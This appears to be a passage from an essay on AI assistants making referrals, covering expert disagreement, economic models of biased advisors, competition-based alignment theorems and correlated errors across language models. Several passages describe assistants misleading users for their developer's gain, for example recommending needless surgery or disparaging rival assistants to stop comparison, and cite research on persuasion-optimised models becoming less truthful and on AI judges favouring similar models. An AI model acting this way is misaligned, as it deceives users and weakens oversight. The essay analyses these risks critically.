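Philosophers call it *epistemic trespassing* when experts pass judgment on fields other than their own. Levy argues that novices who try to settle disputes between experts do something similar and are at least as unreliable. On his account, people use credentials, consensus and similar cues only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university, for example, will trust its graduates. People who trust a bad source extend their trust in the same way, and even conscientious checking will not protect them from being misled.

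His examples are mostly long-running public controversies, such as the one over climate change, in which some participants want to confuse people. Disagreements about a torn cartilage rarely involve anyone with that aim. Still, he has a strong case against an assistant that gives the patient several conflicting opinions and leaves her to choose. As the earlier arithmetic showed, a patient who picks at random whenever two advisors disagree does worse than one who asks only the stronger advisor.

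Levy's account of how trust spreads gives more support to specific referrals. If the patient is right to trust her assistant, she can extend that trust to a surgeon or a guideline it recommends. Levy proposes making reliable sources easier to find and recognise, and good referrals would help with that. But if the assistant is unreliable, its referrals may be no better than its advice.

### Disagreement as a reason to look further

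The patient can also benefit from a disagreement without deciding who is right, by treating it as a reason to find out more. In the earlier arithmetic, she could only choose whether to have surgery. Suppose she can also get a scan. A right choice is worth 1 to her, a wrong one is worth 0, and the scan is worth 0.85 for certain. For example, the scan might always reveal the right choice, but its expense and delay reduce the value to her by 0.15.

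If she asks only the assistant, she should follow its advice, since an expected value of 0.90 is better than the 0.85 she would get from the scan. If she also asks the advisor who is right 70 percent of the time, and the two make their mistakes independently, her position looks like this:

| | How often | Chance the assistant is right | Her best option | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
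| Advisors agree | 66% | 95% | Follow them | 0.630 |
| Advisors disagree | 34% | 79% | Get the scan | 0.34 × 0.85 = 0.289 |
| All cases | 100% | 90% | | 0.919 |

The second opinion raises her expected value from 0.90 to about 0.919, so it is worth getting if its drawbacks amount to less than 0.019. If the right choice is worth $50,000 more to her than the wrong one, that gain is worth $950, which might outweigh another surgeon's fee but perhaps not the fee plus a month of pain on a waiting list. If she were asking about a blister and the right choice were worth only $100 more than the wrong one, the second opinion would be worth $1.90. An assistant would therefore be roughly right to refer her for the knee but not for the blister.

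The second advisor is no more reliable here than in the earlier example, where a second opinion added no right answers, but the patient can now get a scan when the two advisors disagree. How much this helps depends on the scan. If the scan is worth less than about 0.79, she should follow the assistant even after a disagreement, so the second opinion is worthless. If the scan is worth more than about 0.95, she should get it whatever the advisors say. The second opinion is most valuable, at 0.036, when the scan is worth exactly 0.90, because without a second opinion she would be indifferent between getting the scan and following the assistant.

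An assistant considering a referral could therefore ask what the user would do if the other source disagreed. Instead of getting a scan, she might try six weeks of physiotherapy first or have someone examine the knee. If there is nothing more to try and she would follow the assistant anyway, the referral gains her little. A good referral would also tell her about the further step, since otherwise she may just pick the opinion she likes better.

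Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, propose a similar rule for physicians. A physician makes a diagnosis and compares it with a diagnostic program's output. If the two match, the physician can go ahead, and if they differ, the physician can consult a colleague. Kempt and Nagel worry that some physicians will look at the program's answer first and work backwards to a matching diagnosis, so they suggest software that only responds to what the physician has already proposed. Similarly, if the knee patient begins her appointment by telling the surgeon what the assistant recommended, the surgeon's agreement will be weaker evidence that the recommendation is right. She should wait to mention it until the surgeon has given an opinion.

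Jongsma and Sand, replying to Kempt and Nagel, question whether physicians should have to justify a decision further only when there is disagreement. The example supports their doubt. When the two advisors agree, they are both wrong in 3 of 66 cases, and checking further only when they disagree would catch none of these errors. Following their shared advice is still best in this example, but a patient who thought an unnecessary operation much worse than missing a necessary one might want the scan anyway.

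### Thinking for oneself

Another argument for sending users to other sources doesn't depend on accuracy. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that reliable AI answers give people less reason to understand anything for themselves. In Hila's view, people who settle for correct answers without understanding them have less justification for their beliefs and become less able to meet their responsibilities at work and as citizens. The knee patient might make the right choice without knowing why it was right, which would matter if her other knee began to hurt a year later or if her surgeon asked whether anything had changed.

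The argument seems strongest where the goal is understanding. Lange (2026), in *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare*, says that a patient who lets a chatbot's verdict replace her own reasons damages the capacities that psychotherapy is meant to build, such as self-knowledge and critical reflection. He thinks she should give its output only as much weight as its proven reliability justifies. He isn't sure she can keep this up, because people who talk to a chatbot for a long time tend to start treating it as a person and may come to defer to it too much.

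But a person can think for herself without working everything out alone. Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, treat autonomy as a matter of degree and count both figuring things out oneself and trusting others with good reason as part of it. *Epistemic Deferral, Gnoseology and Intellectual Ethics* (2025) likewise treats inquiring for oneself as compatible with deferring to authorities for knowledge one couldn't acquire alone.

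On this more modest account, a second source can make the patient more autonomous by giving her a better reason to trust the advice she follows, but it won't always do so. If she asks two sources only for a verdict and goes ahead because they agree, she may be more likely to be right, but she understands her knee no better than before. One assistant that explains the choice patiently might improve her understanding more than a second surgeon who has only ten minutes. The argument from autonomy therefore supports changing how assistants answer at least as much as it supports referrals.

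### Proposals for more trustworthy assistants

Marchal and colleagues propose changes of both kinds. They want AI systems to support people's reasoning instead of replacing it. For example, if a user wants that kind of help, a system might ask what she thinks of the structure of her notes before offering to turn them into an essay. They also want systems to show competence, intellectual virtues such as honesty and humility, and what they call falsifiability.

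A user or an auditor could show a falsifiable answer to be wrong. On request, the system would set out its evidence, say how much weight it gave to conflicting findings and state when its conclusion would no longer hold. This would make referrals much more useful. If the assistant recommends physiotherapy but adds that its advice would change if the knee locks, the patient knows what to ask a surgeon to check.

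On this account, competence includes knowing why experts disagree, for example because data are missing or because they interpret the same data differently. It also includes recognising when scientists have reached a firm consensus despite a loud fringe. An assistant without this ability could do harm by referring users elsewhere, because it might present a crank as the other side of an open debate.

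Some of the proposals concern the sources around the assistant. When two trustworthy AI agents give conflicting information, a third "verifier" agent could examine the records of how each reached its answer. This would serve roughly the same purpose as the scan in the example, although the verifier would examine records rather than the knee itself. The researchers also suggest "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural knowledge vetted by people and maintained by libraries and universities. One of their concerns is that AI agents could produce material that looks like agreement among several independent sources. A user referred to such material would become more confident without having learned anything. The researchers also want continued investment in academics, librarians and journalists. Plural sourcing depends on this investment because the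 assistant needs experts to refer users to.

They acknowledge that users may find additional perspectives unhelpful, irrelevant or pedantic, and that long explanations can make people ignore the details or trust the system too much. They suggest that, by default, the system should supply context that matters and leave the user in control, though they don't claim to know how much friction is best. For the knee patient, this default might mean a clear recommendation, a sentence on what would change it and the name of someone who could check it, with no lecture if she decides not to ask.

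## The case for leaving the choice to users and competition

The knee patient can ask a second assistant at any time. On the competition view, that freedom makes referrals unnecessary, because a company whose assistant gives bad advice will lose users to its rivals. Newspapers compete in much the same way, and readers don't expect one to recommend the others.

Supporters can add that a referral is itself advice. If a company profits from knee surgery, its assistant could refer a user to a surgeon who operates on nearly everyone, and she would probably take his agreement as confirmation. The company can't arrange this if she picks the second source herself.

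This worry is about motives, whereas the earlier arithmetic was about honest mistakes. An advisor with something to gain may know the right answer and still want her to act on a different one. Economists have studied such advisors for decades and can say fairly precisely when having several of them helps.

### Advisors with something to gain

Suppose 100 patients ask an AI assistant whether to have surgery, and surgery is right for 30 of them. The assistant can tell which 30, but its developer wants as many operations as possible. The developer can have it recommend surgery to those 30 and to 30 of the other 70. A patient who knows this and is told to have surgery has an even chance of needing it, so she has no reason to refuse. If all 100 follow the advice, 30 rightly have surgery, 30 have it needlessly and 40 rightly avoid it. That makes 70 good decisions, the same number as if they had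 all ignored the assistant and refused surgery.

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a more general version in which a user makes several yes-or-no guesses and the assistant's objective is to get as many yeses as possible. The paper proves that she can expect at most one and a half times as many correct guesses as she would make without the assistant. If the answers are unrelated, she gains nothing.

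Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that having more advisors can help a listener learn the truth. According to the summary of their result in *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011), the truth comes out if the listener can verify the advisors' messages and, whatever the truth is, at least one advisor wants it known. A surgeon who profits from operations will show a patient any scan that favours surgery, and a physiotherapy clinic will show her any scan that favours exercise, so she learns the answer either way. But this depends on her being able to check what they show her, which may be harder with an AI assistant because it can invent a study.

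Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, consider a person who consults two biased experts in turn and can't verify what they say. Consulting the second expert never helps if both lean the same way, but always helps if they lean in opposite directions. Even then, the full truth comes out only if the experts can rebut each other in a longer debate. So in this model, a patient who distrusts a surgeon's motives should see a physiotherapist next, because a second surgeon who also earns money from operations would add nothing.

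These models treat the decision as having one dimension, such as how much treatment to have. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found that the number of dimensions matters a great deal. The patient might have to decide how much to spend on treatment and how long to rest before running again. A clinic wants her to spend more but has no stake in how long she rests, while her running coach wants her back early but doesn't care what she spends. If both know enough to answer, she can ask the clinic about rest and the coach about money, and believe them both.

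This method works whatever the size of each bias, but the two biases can't lie along the same line, whether they point the same way or opposite ways. Battaglini's 1999 draft cites the 1977 debate over the US Clean Air Act, in which environmental groups presented evidence about health, the car industry talked mainly about jobs, and legislators learned a good deal from the two together. But the patient has to know what each advisor wants, and she may have little idea what an AI company wants her to do about her knee.

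Competition does not always bring out more information, as an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica shows. Two drug companies each sell a drug that has a 20 percent chance of working well for a given customer. Half the customers will buy whichever drug looks better, even if it is unlikely to work well. The others will buy a drug only if it is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can either say nothing or let every customer find out whether its own drug would work for them. The table gives the share of all customers who buy from company 1, then from company 2.

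| | Company 2 says nothing | Company 2 discloses |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 says nothing** | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| **Company 1 discloses** | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Each company sells more by disclosing nothing, whatever the other does, so customers learn nothing. If the companies colluded to maximise their total sales, both would disclose, and customers would be better informed than they are under competition.

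The outcome changes if each company can also disclose how well its rival's drug works, because each would then want to expose the other's failures. Gentzkow and Kamenica generalise this result. If each advisor alone could supply any information that the whole group could supply together, competition never leaves people less informed than collusion would, whatever the advisors want. If some advisors can't do this, competition sometimes leaves people less informed.

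This is encouraging for questions about knees, since any assistant can discuss any treatment, but less so for the question of which assistant to trust if each one will discuss only itself. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that no advisor can drown out the others with useless messages, which is doubtful for systems that can produce pages of text in seconds.

There is some evidence that adding advisors helps in practice. *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which two competing senders revealed more in total than a single sender did. It is less clear how many advisors are needed. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020) models rivals who each disclose information about their own offer. Each discloses more as the number of rivals grows, but they disclose everything only as that number approaches infinity.

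### Emergent alignment via competition

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, apply this kind of theory to AI assistants. They ask whether a user can do as well with several assistants whose objectives differ from hers as she could with one that was perfectly *aligned*, meaning that it had exactly her objectives. Their model has one user and several companies, and it runs as follows:

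1. Each company commits to a conversation rule, which settles how its assistant will respond to anything the user might say. Training a model and releasing it is roughly this kind of commitment.
2. The user learns these rules and decides how to question the assistants.
3. She talks to them, combines what they tell her with what she already knows, and acts.
4. She and the companies each receive a payoff between 0 and 1, which depends on what she did and on the facts of her case.

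A company in this model cares what the user does, no matter whose assistant she used. The researchers look at *equilibria*, in which no company could do better by changing its rule while the others keep theirs.

They don't assume that any company shares the user's interests. They assume instead that some weighted average of the companies' payoffs comes close to hers. All the weighted averages of a set of payoff functions together make up its *convex hull*, so this is the convex hull condition. If *u* is the user's payoff and *U*₁ to *U*ₖ are the companies' payoffs, there must be weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

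|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε*

for every action *a* she could take and every state of the facts *y*. The number *ε* is the largest gap between the average and her own payoff. Adding a company can only make the condition easier to satisfy, because its weight can always be zero.

The main example is a doctor choosing drugs with the help of assistants that drug companies have built or sponsored. Each company wants patients to get better, but also wants them to take its own product. The same reasoning applies to a knee patient choosing between painkillers from company A and company B. Suppose the drug that suits her is worth 0.7 to her and the other is worth 0.3. Each company's payoff equals hers, plus 0.3 if she takes its drug or minus 0.3 if she takes its rival's.

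| | Her payoff | Company A | Company B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A suits her, and she takes A | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Drug A suits her, but she takes B | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Drug B suits her, but she takes A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Drug B suits her, and she takes B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Each company always prefers that she take its own drug, so neither is a trustworthy advisor on its own. But when one company makes a sale, the other loses one, so their biases cancel and the average in the last column equals her own payoff in every row. The condition therefore holds with *ε* equal to zero.

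If only company A offers an assistant and each drug suits half of all patients, the assistant tells the patient nothing useful. She has no reason to prefer either drug, so she takes drug A. Her average payoff is 0.5, company A's is 0.8 and company B's is 0.2. Then company B releases a competing assistant that honestly tells her which drug suits her. She switches to it, and her average rises to 0.7. Company B's average also rises to 0.7, so the company gains from honesty, even though it would have preferred her to take drug B every time. Company A's average falls to 0.7, and it can't win her back with a less honest assistant.

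The general proof works the same way. When her payoff is an average of the companies' payoffs, any change that makes her better off must also make at least one company better off. As long as she could gain from an honest assistant, some company has a reason to offer one, so the market isn't yet in equilibrium.

### What the three theorems require

Collina and colleagues prove three main theorems. In the first, the user consults every assistant. If a perfectly aligned assistant could lead her to the best action given everything she and the companies know, then in any equilibrium she does at most 2*ε* worse than she would with that assistant. For example, if the weighted average is always within *ε* = 0.05 of her own payoff, she loses at most 0.1.

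The second theorem requires less sophisticated reasoning from the user. In each round of conversation, she honestly reports how good she currently expects each action to be. At the end, she is more likely to choose an action the better it looks, but she doesn't always choose the best-looking one. The number *λ* measures how strongly she favours better-looking actions, and she loses at most log(number of actions) ÷ *λ* from her occasional poor choices. With two actions and *λ* equal to 10, that is about 0.07. She also loses up to 2*ε*, as before, and a further amount that shrinks as the conversations get longer.

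That further amount shrinks very slowly. For a choice between two actions, the formulas in the proof require about 120 trillion rounds of conversation to guarantee, with 95 percent probability, that her estimates are within 0.1 of the truth. This is a worst-case bound. Real conversations may reach that accuracy much sooner, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

The second theorem also requires that the user's information and the assistant's be substitutes, so that having one makes the other less useful. But a patient's information may often be of little use without her assistant's, and vice versa. For example, she knows that her knee locks on the stairs, and the assistant has the medical knowledge to interpret this.

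In the third theorem, the user evaluates all the assistants in advance, picks the one that would serve her best on average, and consults only that one. She again gets within 2*ε* of what a perfectly aligned assistant would give her, and this time the proof needs no further assumption about what such an assistant could teach her. This is the most useful of the three results for the competition view because it means a sole source can be safe, provided the user compared it with its rivals before settling on it and the companies knew that she would.

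### Testing the condition on data

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted average of imperfect assistants can come closer to a person's values than any single assistant does. In the first experiment, a language model told to judge like an ordinary person scored 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, and its scores stood in for the user's values. The researchers then created 100 slightly different assistants by rewording the instructions. They chose the non-negative weights that best reproduced the user's scores on some scenarios, then tested those weights on others. The weighted average had an average squared error about 52 percent lower than that of the best single assistant.

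The second experiment used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, with the average human rating of each film as the target. The best weighted combination cut the error by about 75 percent, or 71 percent if the weights had to add up to 1. A simple average did worse than the best single assistant. Good combinations used only about 18 of the 100 assistants for ETHICS and 26 for MovieLens.

The third experiment used real survey answers from OpinionQA, a dataset built from Pew's opinion polls, and nine language models' answers to the same questions. The researchers sampled 50 people from each of several surveys and tried to reproduce each person's answers from the models' answers. The best non-negative combination consistently beat the best single model, and the error generally fell as they added models.

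These results make the condition more plausible, but they fall well short of showing that it holds in the form the theorems require. The experiments measured average error, while *ε* in the formula is the largest error over all actions and facts. The 100 assistants in the first two experiments were one model with different instructions, so the researchers largely determined how they differed. The data also concern opinions and tastes, so we can't infer from them whether the commercial interests of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic cancel out when a patient asks about surgery.

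In simulations of the version of the game in which the user picks one assistant, with up to five or six companies, her payoff was never below the level the theory predicts and was usually above it. In most cases, going from one company to two improved it significantly. This suggests that even a small market can help, at least when the user can work out exactly how good each assistant is.

### Whether the assumptions hold

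The drug companies' biases cancel because each company's sale is its rival's loss, but companies that build general assistants may share biases, such as an interest in keeping users talking. In the earlier surgery example, a second developer that also wanted more operations would have no reason to make its assistant more honest than the first, because the assistant could win the patient over only by recommending fewer needless operations. She would make 70 good decisions out of 100, the same as if she had asked nobody. More companies of this kind wouldn't help her, whether or not their assistants also share honest errors.

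Competition may make assistants more alike. According to *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026), Raghavan showed in 2024 that competing generative models tend to produce similar content, though stronger competition can counteract this. The theorems also assume that the user correctly judges how much each assistant helps her, but real users may reward answers that merely please them. If patients choose the assistant that sounds most confident about their knees, for example, companies will compete to make their assistants sound confident. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found that optimising language models to win over audiences such as customers and voters could make the models less truthful, even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful.

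Assuming that companies commit to a conversation rule is reasonable for an AI model that stays fixed after its release. The assumption is less reasonable when a company changes the model's instructions or the assistant adapts to what it remembers about a user. The patient could then learn less from her earlier comparison about the advice she'll get today. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that theoretical models without commitment may become more relevant as AI systems change more over time.

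The original theorems also assume only one user, or many who all want the same thing. The follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), allows users with different aims and compares two kinds of market. In one, each company can give different users different assistants. If a version of the convex hull condition holds for each user, everyone still does about as well as they would with an aligned assistant that had only the information the companies share.

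In the other market, a company must offer everyone the same assistant, and the guarantee can fail completely. With two companies and two users, for example, the first company might want the first user to be well informed but care more about keeping the second uninformed. The second company might have the reverse preferences. Neither can inform one user without informing the other, so both may release assistants that tell nobody anything useful.

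Personalisation solves this problem but may make it harder for users to rely on other people's comparisons. When everyone gets the same assistant, a patient who never compares can benefit from reviewers and other users who do. If her assistant treats her differently from them, she can learn less about her own case from their experience and has to do more of the comparing herself.

This is a lot to expect of her. To use the third theorem, she would have to know how well each assistant would serve her across all the questions she might ask. Even afterwards, she may not be able to tell whether an assistant's advice about her knee was good, as Levy's point about brake pads suggests. She could instead consult every assistant each time, as in the first theorem, but then she would have to interpret the answers correctly in light of each company's motives. Pew's figures suggest that many people use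 more than one chatbot, but not that they compare them in either of these ways.

### When companies ignore one another

An appendix to *Emergent Alignment via Competition* shows that consulting several biased advisors isn't enough if the advisors don't expect the user to consult more than one. A judge must convict or acquit a defendant who is guilty with probability two-thirds. Her payoff is 2 for the right verdict and 1 for the wrong one. A prosecutor gains only from convictions and a defence attorney only from acquittals, though each gains more when the verdict is correct. Their payoffs add up to the judge's, so their biases cancel just as the drug companies' do.

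Now suppose each lawyer acts as if the judge will hear nobody else. The prosecutor has no reason to reveal anything, because the judge would convict on the initial odds anyway. The defence attorney says "innocent" whenever the defendant is innocent, and also half the time when he is guilty. When the judge hears "innocent", she considers guilt and innocence equally likely and acquits, because she breaks ties in favour of the defendant. Her average payoff is 5/3, compared with 2 if she always knew the truth.

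The judge would also average 5/3 if she ignored both lawyers and convicted everyone, so hearing two advisors with perfectly opposed biases has gained her nothing. In the model, if the lawyers knew that she would hear both of them, they would have to take account of each other, and she would learn the truth in every equilibrium.

The same could happen to a patient who consults two assistants when hardly anyone else does. The companies would have designed their assistants for people who ask only one, so she would get answers suited to those people. Competition would protect her only if companies expected that enough users would compare assistants, or rely on someone who had compared them.

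### Assistants that discourage comparison

An assistant can therefore undermine competition by discouraging its users from looking elsewhere. Suppose company A's assistant tells the patient that other assistants are unreliable about medicines, and she believes it. She never tries company B's honest assistant, so she takes drug A and averages 0.5 instead of 0.7. If most patients do the same, company B gains little by making its assistant honest, so the few patients who compare assistants may find nothing better.

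An assistant that never mentions its rivals does less damage, because users remain free to look. The competition view allows this silence but relies on people having some other reason to compare assistants. If most don't, an occasional suggestion to try the question elsewhere would strengthen the competitive pressure that is supposed to make such suggestions unnecessary. Supporters of competition could reasonably prefer to leave comparing assistants to reviewers, employers and independent testers, who can check hundreds of answers rather than the two a patient can.

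Supporters of competition can't consistently defend an assistant that exaggerates its advantages over rivals or evades questions about them. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's example, drug companies left customers uninformed when each could disclose only its own results. Full disclosure became possible once each could reveal its rival's results. Whether a company will let its assistant speak as freely about competitors depends on its commercial incentives and competition law. But if the patient asks whether another assistant might advise her differently about her knee, supporters of competition should, by their own reasoning, want her to get an honest answer.

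## How much a second source adds when advisors share errors

Whether a second assistant would improve the advice the knee patient gets depends partly on how often the two assistants make the same mistakes. The earlier arithmetic assumed that a second advisor's errors were independent of the assistant's. Two AI models that learned from much of the same text and read the same description of her knee probably don't make independent errors. A surgeon's errors may not be independent of the assistant's either.

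### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for asking many advisors is a theorem published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician. It applies to a group that answers a yes-or-no question by majority vote, when every member has the same better-than-even chance of being right and their errors are independent. A larger group is then more likely to be right than a smaller one (with odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100 percent as it grows.

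Suppose three advisors are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. But if the three are copies of one model and always give the same answer, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time, the same as one alone.

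Advisors can make related errors without influencing one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that shared evidence, concepts, methods and even distractions can all make people wrong together. For example, the assistant that gets 78 of 80 routine questions right gets only 12 of 20 right when the answer depends on a physical examination. If a rival has the same record, and the two err independently within each kind of question, both will be wrong on about 3 questions in 100, because neither can examine a patient and most of their mistakes fall on the same 20 questions. If their errors were independent overall, both would be wrong on only 1 in 100.

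Shared causes can also make a majority worse than a single advisor. If the medical literature contains a common mistake about torn cartilage, each assistant might be right only 40 percent of the time on questions that involve it. A majority of three would then be right 35 percent of the time, even if their remaining errors were independent.

### The effective number of advisors

Score each advisor 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The correlation between two advisors' scores, *r*, is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always wrong on the same questions. The average score of *n* advisors has a variance 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times as large as it would be if their errors were independent. So *n* advisors who are all correlated at *r* carry about as much information as

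*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Five advisors with a correlation of 0.6 count as 5 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.5. Asking more of them hardly helps, because at that correlation the effective number never exceeds 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied this formula to AI models acting as judges. Each judge chose the better of two responses to a prompt, and the researchers compared its choices with trusted labels. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as 1.41 independent judges. Their majority was right 93.3 percent of the time, barely more than their average of 92 percent. On a second set of pairs, about safety, the majority did slightly worse than the average judge.

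Choosing models from different companies made little difference to how correlated their errors were. The average correlation was 0.42 among leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download, lowered the correlation to 0.07. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and a mixed panel of eleven models did worse than the three leading models from different companies.

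Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict how often a majority will be right. Counting cases is clearer for a patient with two assistants. Suppose each answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 86 |
| They disagree | 18 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 6 |
| Chance they are right when they agree | 98.8% | 93.4% |

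The rival contradicts nine of the first assistant's ten mistakes if their errors are independent, but only four if their errors have a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, if the two agree that the patient should have surgery, her confidence should rise from 90 percent to about 93, rather than the 99 percent she might have expected.

The rival may still be worth asking. In the earlier example, the patient could get a scan worth 0.85 to her whenever two advisors disagreed. On the same assumptions, a rival as accurate as her assistant adds 0.063 × (1 − *r*) to the value of her decision. At a correlation of 0.56, that is 0.028, which is more than the 0.019 she gained from an independent advisor who was right 70 percent of the time. Asking also takes only a minute, so a modest gain can justify it.

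### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models and about 14,000 questions, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models and about 12,000 questions with more options, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

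A second assistant's answer can help a patient choose among several treatments even when that answer is wrong. If one assistant recommends an injection and the other an operation, the patient knows at least one is mistaken. By the 60 percent figure, however, two mistaken assistants would usually recommend the same wrong treatment.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that allows for the agreement one would expect from accuracy alone:

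(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

Two independent assistants that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on 82 percent of yes-or-no questions. If they actually agree on 92 percent, the measure is (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. The full version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option. The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, as assistants are.

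One possible explanation is that progress removes the mistakes unique to a model faster than the ones it shares with others. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a theoretical study of markets for expert services, builds this assumption into its model. If the explanation is right, a rising correlation doesn't necessarily leave users worse off. Suppose two assistants improve from 20 mistakes each in 100 questions to 10, and the number they share falls from 8 to 6. The correlation rises from 0.25 to 0.56, but a patient who asks both is less likely to find them agreeing on a wrong answer. Checking does help her less than before, because the second assistant is now right on only 4 of the 10 questions the first gets wrong, compared with 12 of 20 earlier.

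Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a whole group fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2 percent, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted that they would all fail on about 2.3 percent. The exact rate is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems. No vote among those models could have got any of the 17 right.

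Multiple-choice tests may also overstate how reliable a group of models is, since users don't supply a list of possible answers. When Chen made models write out their answers to graduate-level science questions, all the models got the same 12.7 percent of questions wrong.

Voting does poorly even when some model has the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5 percent of questions correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 was correct on 84.3 percent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so another model had the correct answer for about five-sixths of the questions the best model missed. Someone who compared all 15 would have seen those disagreements but would not have known which model to believe.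 Chen tried four automated methods of choosing the right model for each question, and none gained much over always using the best one. So a rival assistant is more useful for alerting a user to a possible mistake than for adding a vote to a majority.

Models also share errors when forecasting, not just on multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. The gap between people and models may be smaller than it looks, because the human range comes from other research and because forecasters who all give sensible odds will still err in the same direction when something surprising happens.

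Asking the same assistant again helps even less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate unfamiliar quantities. One model's repeated answers to a question varied randomly around its typical answer, so averaging them removed the random variation but not the error in the typical answer. Different models' typical errors were correlated at 0.83, or between 0.60 and 0.69 on measures less sensitive to extreme values.

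### Open-ended questions

Many personal questions have no single right answer. The knee patient might ask how to stay fit while she recovers, and want a second assistant for fresh ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar their responses were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means essentially identical. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

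Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores exaggerate the sameness. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for pairs of responses to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. When Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same request, 20 to 32 percent still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two or three times as often, so some sameness remains. But neither study measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be.

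Even in the new analysis, 80.5 percent of the responses about time mentioned a river, so the patient may get much the same suggestions from another assistant. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied, so she could first ask her own assistant for less obvious ideas.

### Asking a rival to check an answer

The patient could paste the first assistant's answer into the rival and ask whether it is correct, instead of asking her original question again. Goel and colleagues tested something similar by having nine models mark other models' written answers right or wrong without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. Kim and colleagues likewise found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks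 a mistake as correct when it would have made the same one.

As with the surgeon, the patient will therefore learn more if the rival gives its own opinion first. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) similarly recommends that when AI agents review scientific work, each agent's assessment be recorded before it sees the others'. He also recommends recording which model each agent runs on, since agents that look separate may share one. A patient who consults two assistants with different names may likewise be asking the same model twice.

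### Whether dependent agreement counts for anything

Philosophers disagree about how much agreement between advisors should count when one relied on the other. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, imagines someone cheating in a logic exam. She sees that Anna has given one answer while Beth and Chad have given the other. All three are equally good at logic, so she has reason to favour Beth and Chad's answer. But if Chad copied from Beth, it seems that his answer should add nothing to hers. Adam Elga calls this principle "completely uncontroversial".

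Jennifer Lackey rejects it. She points out that Chad might have copied with care. If he checked Beth's working first, her answer has passed a test that Anna's has not. If he only satisfied himself that Beth was reliable, his agreement is still some evidence that she is. Lackey accepts that Chad adds nothing if he copies blindly, but attributes this to his irrationality. Someone who would have copied any answer is not Beth's equal as a thinker, so the case doesn't show how to treat equals who depend on one another.

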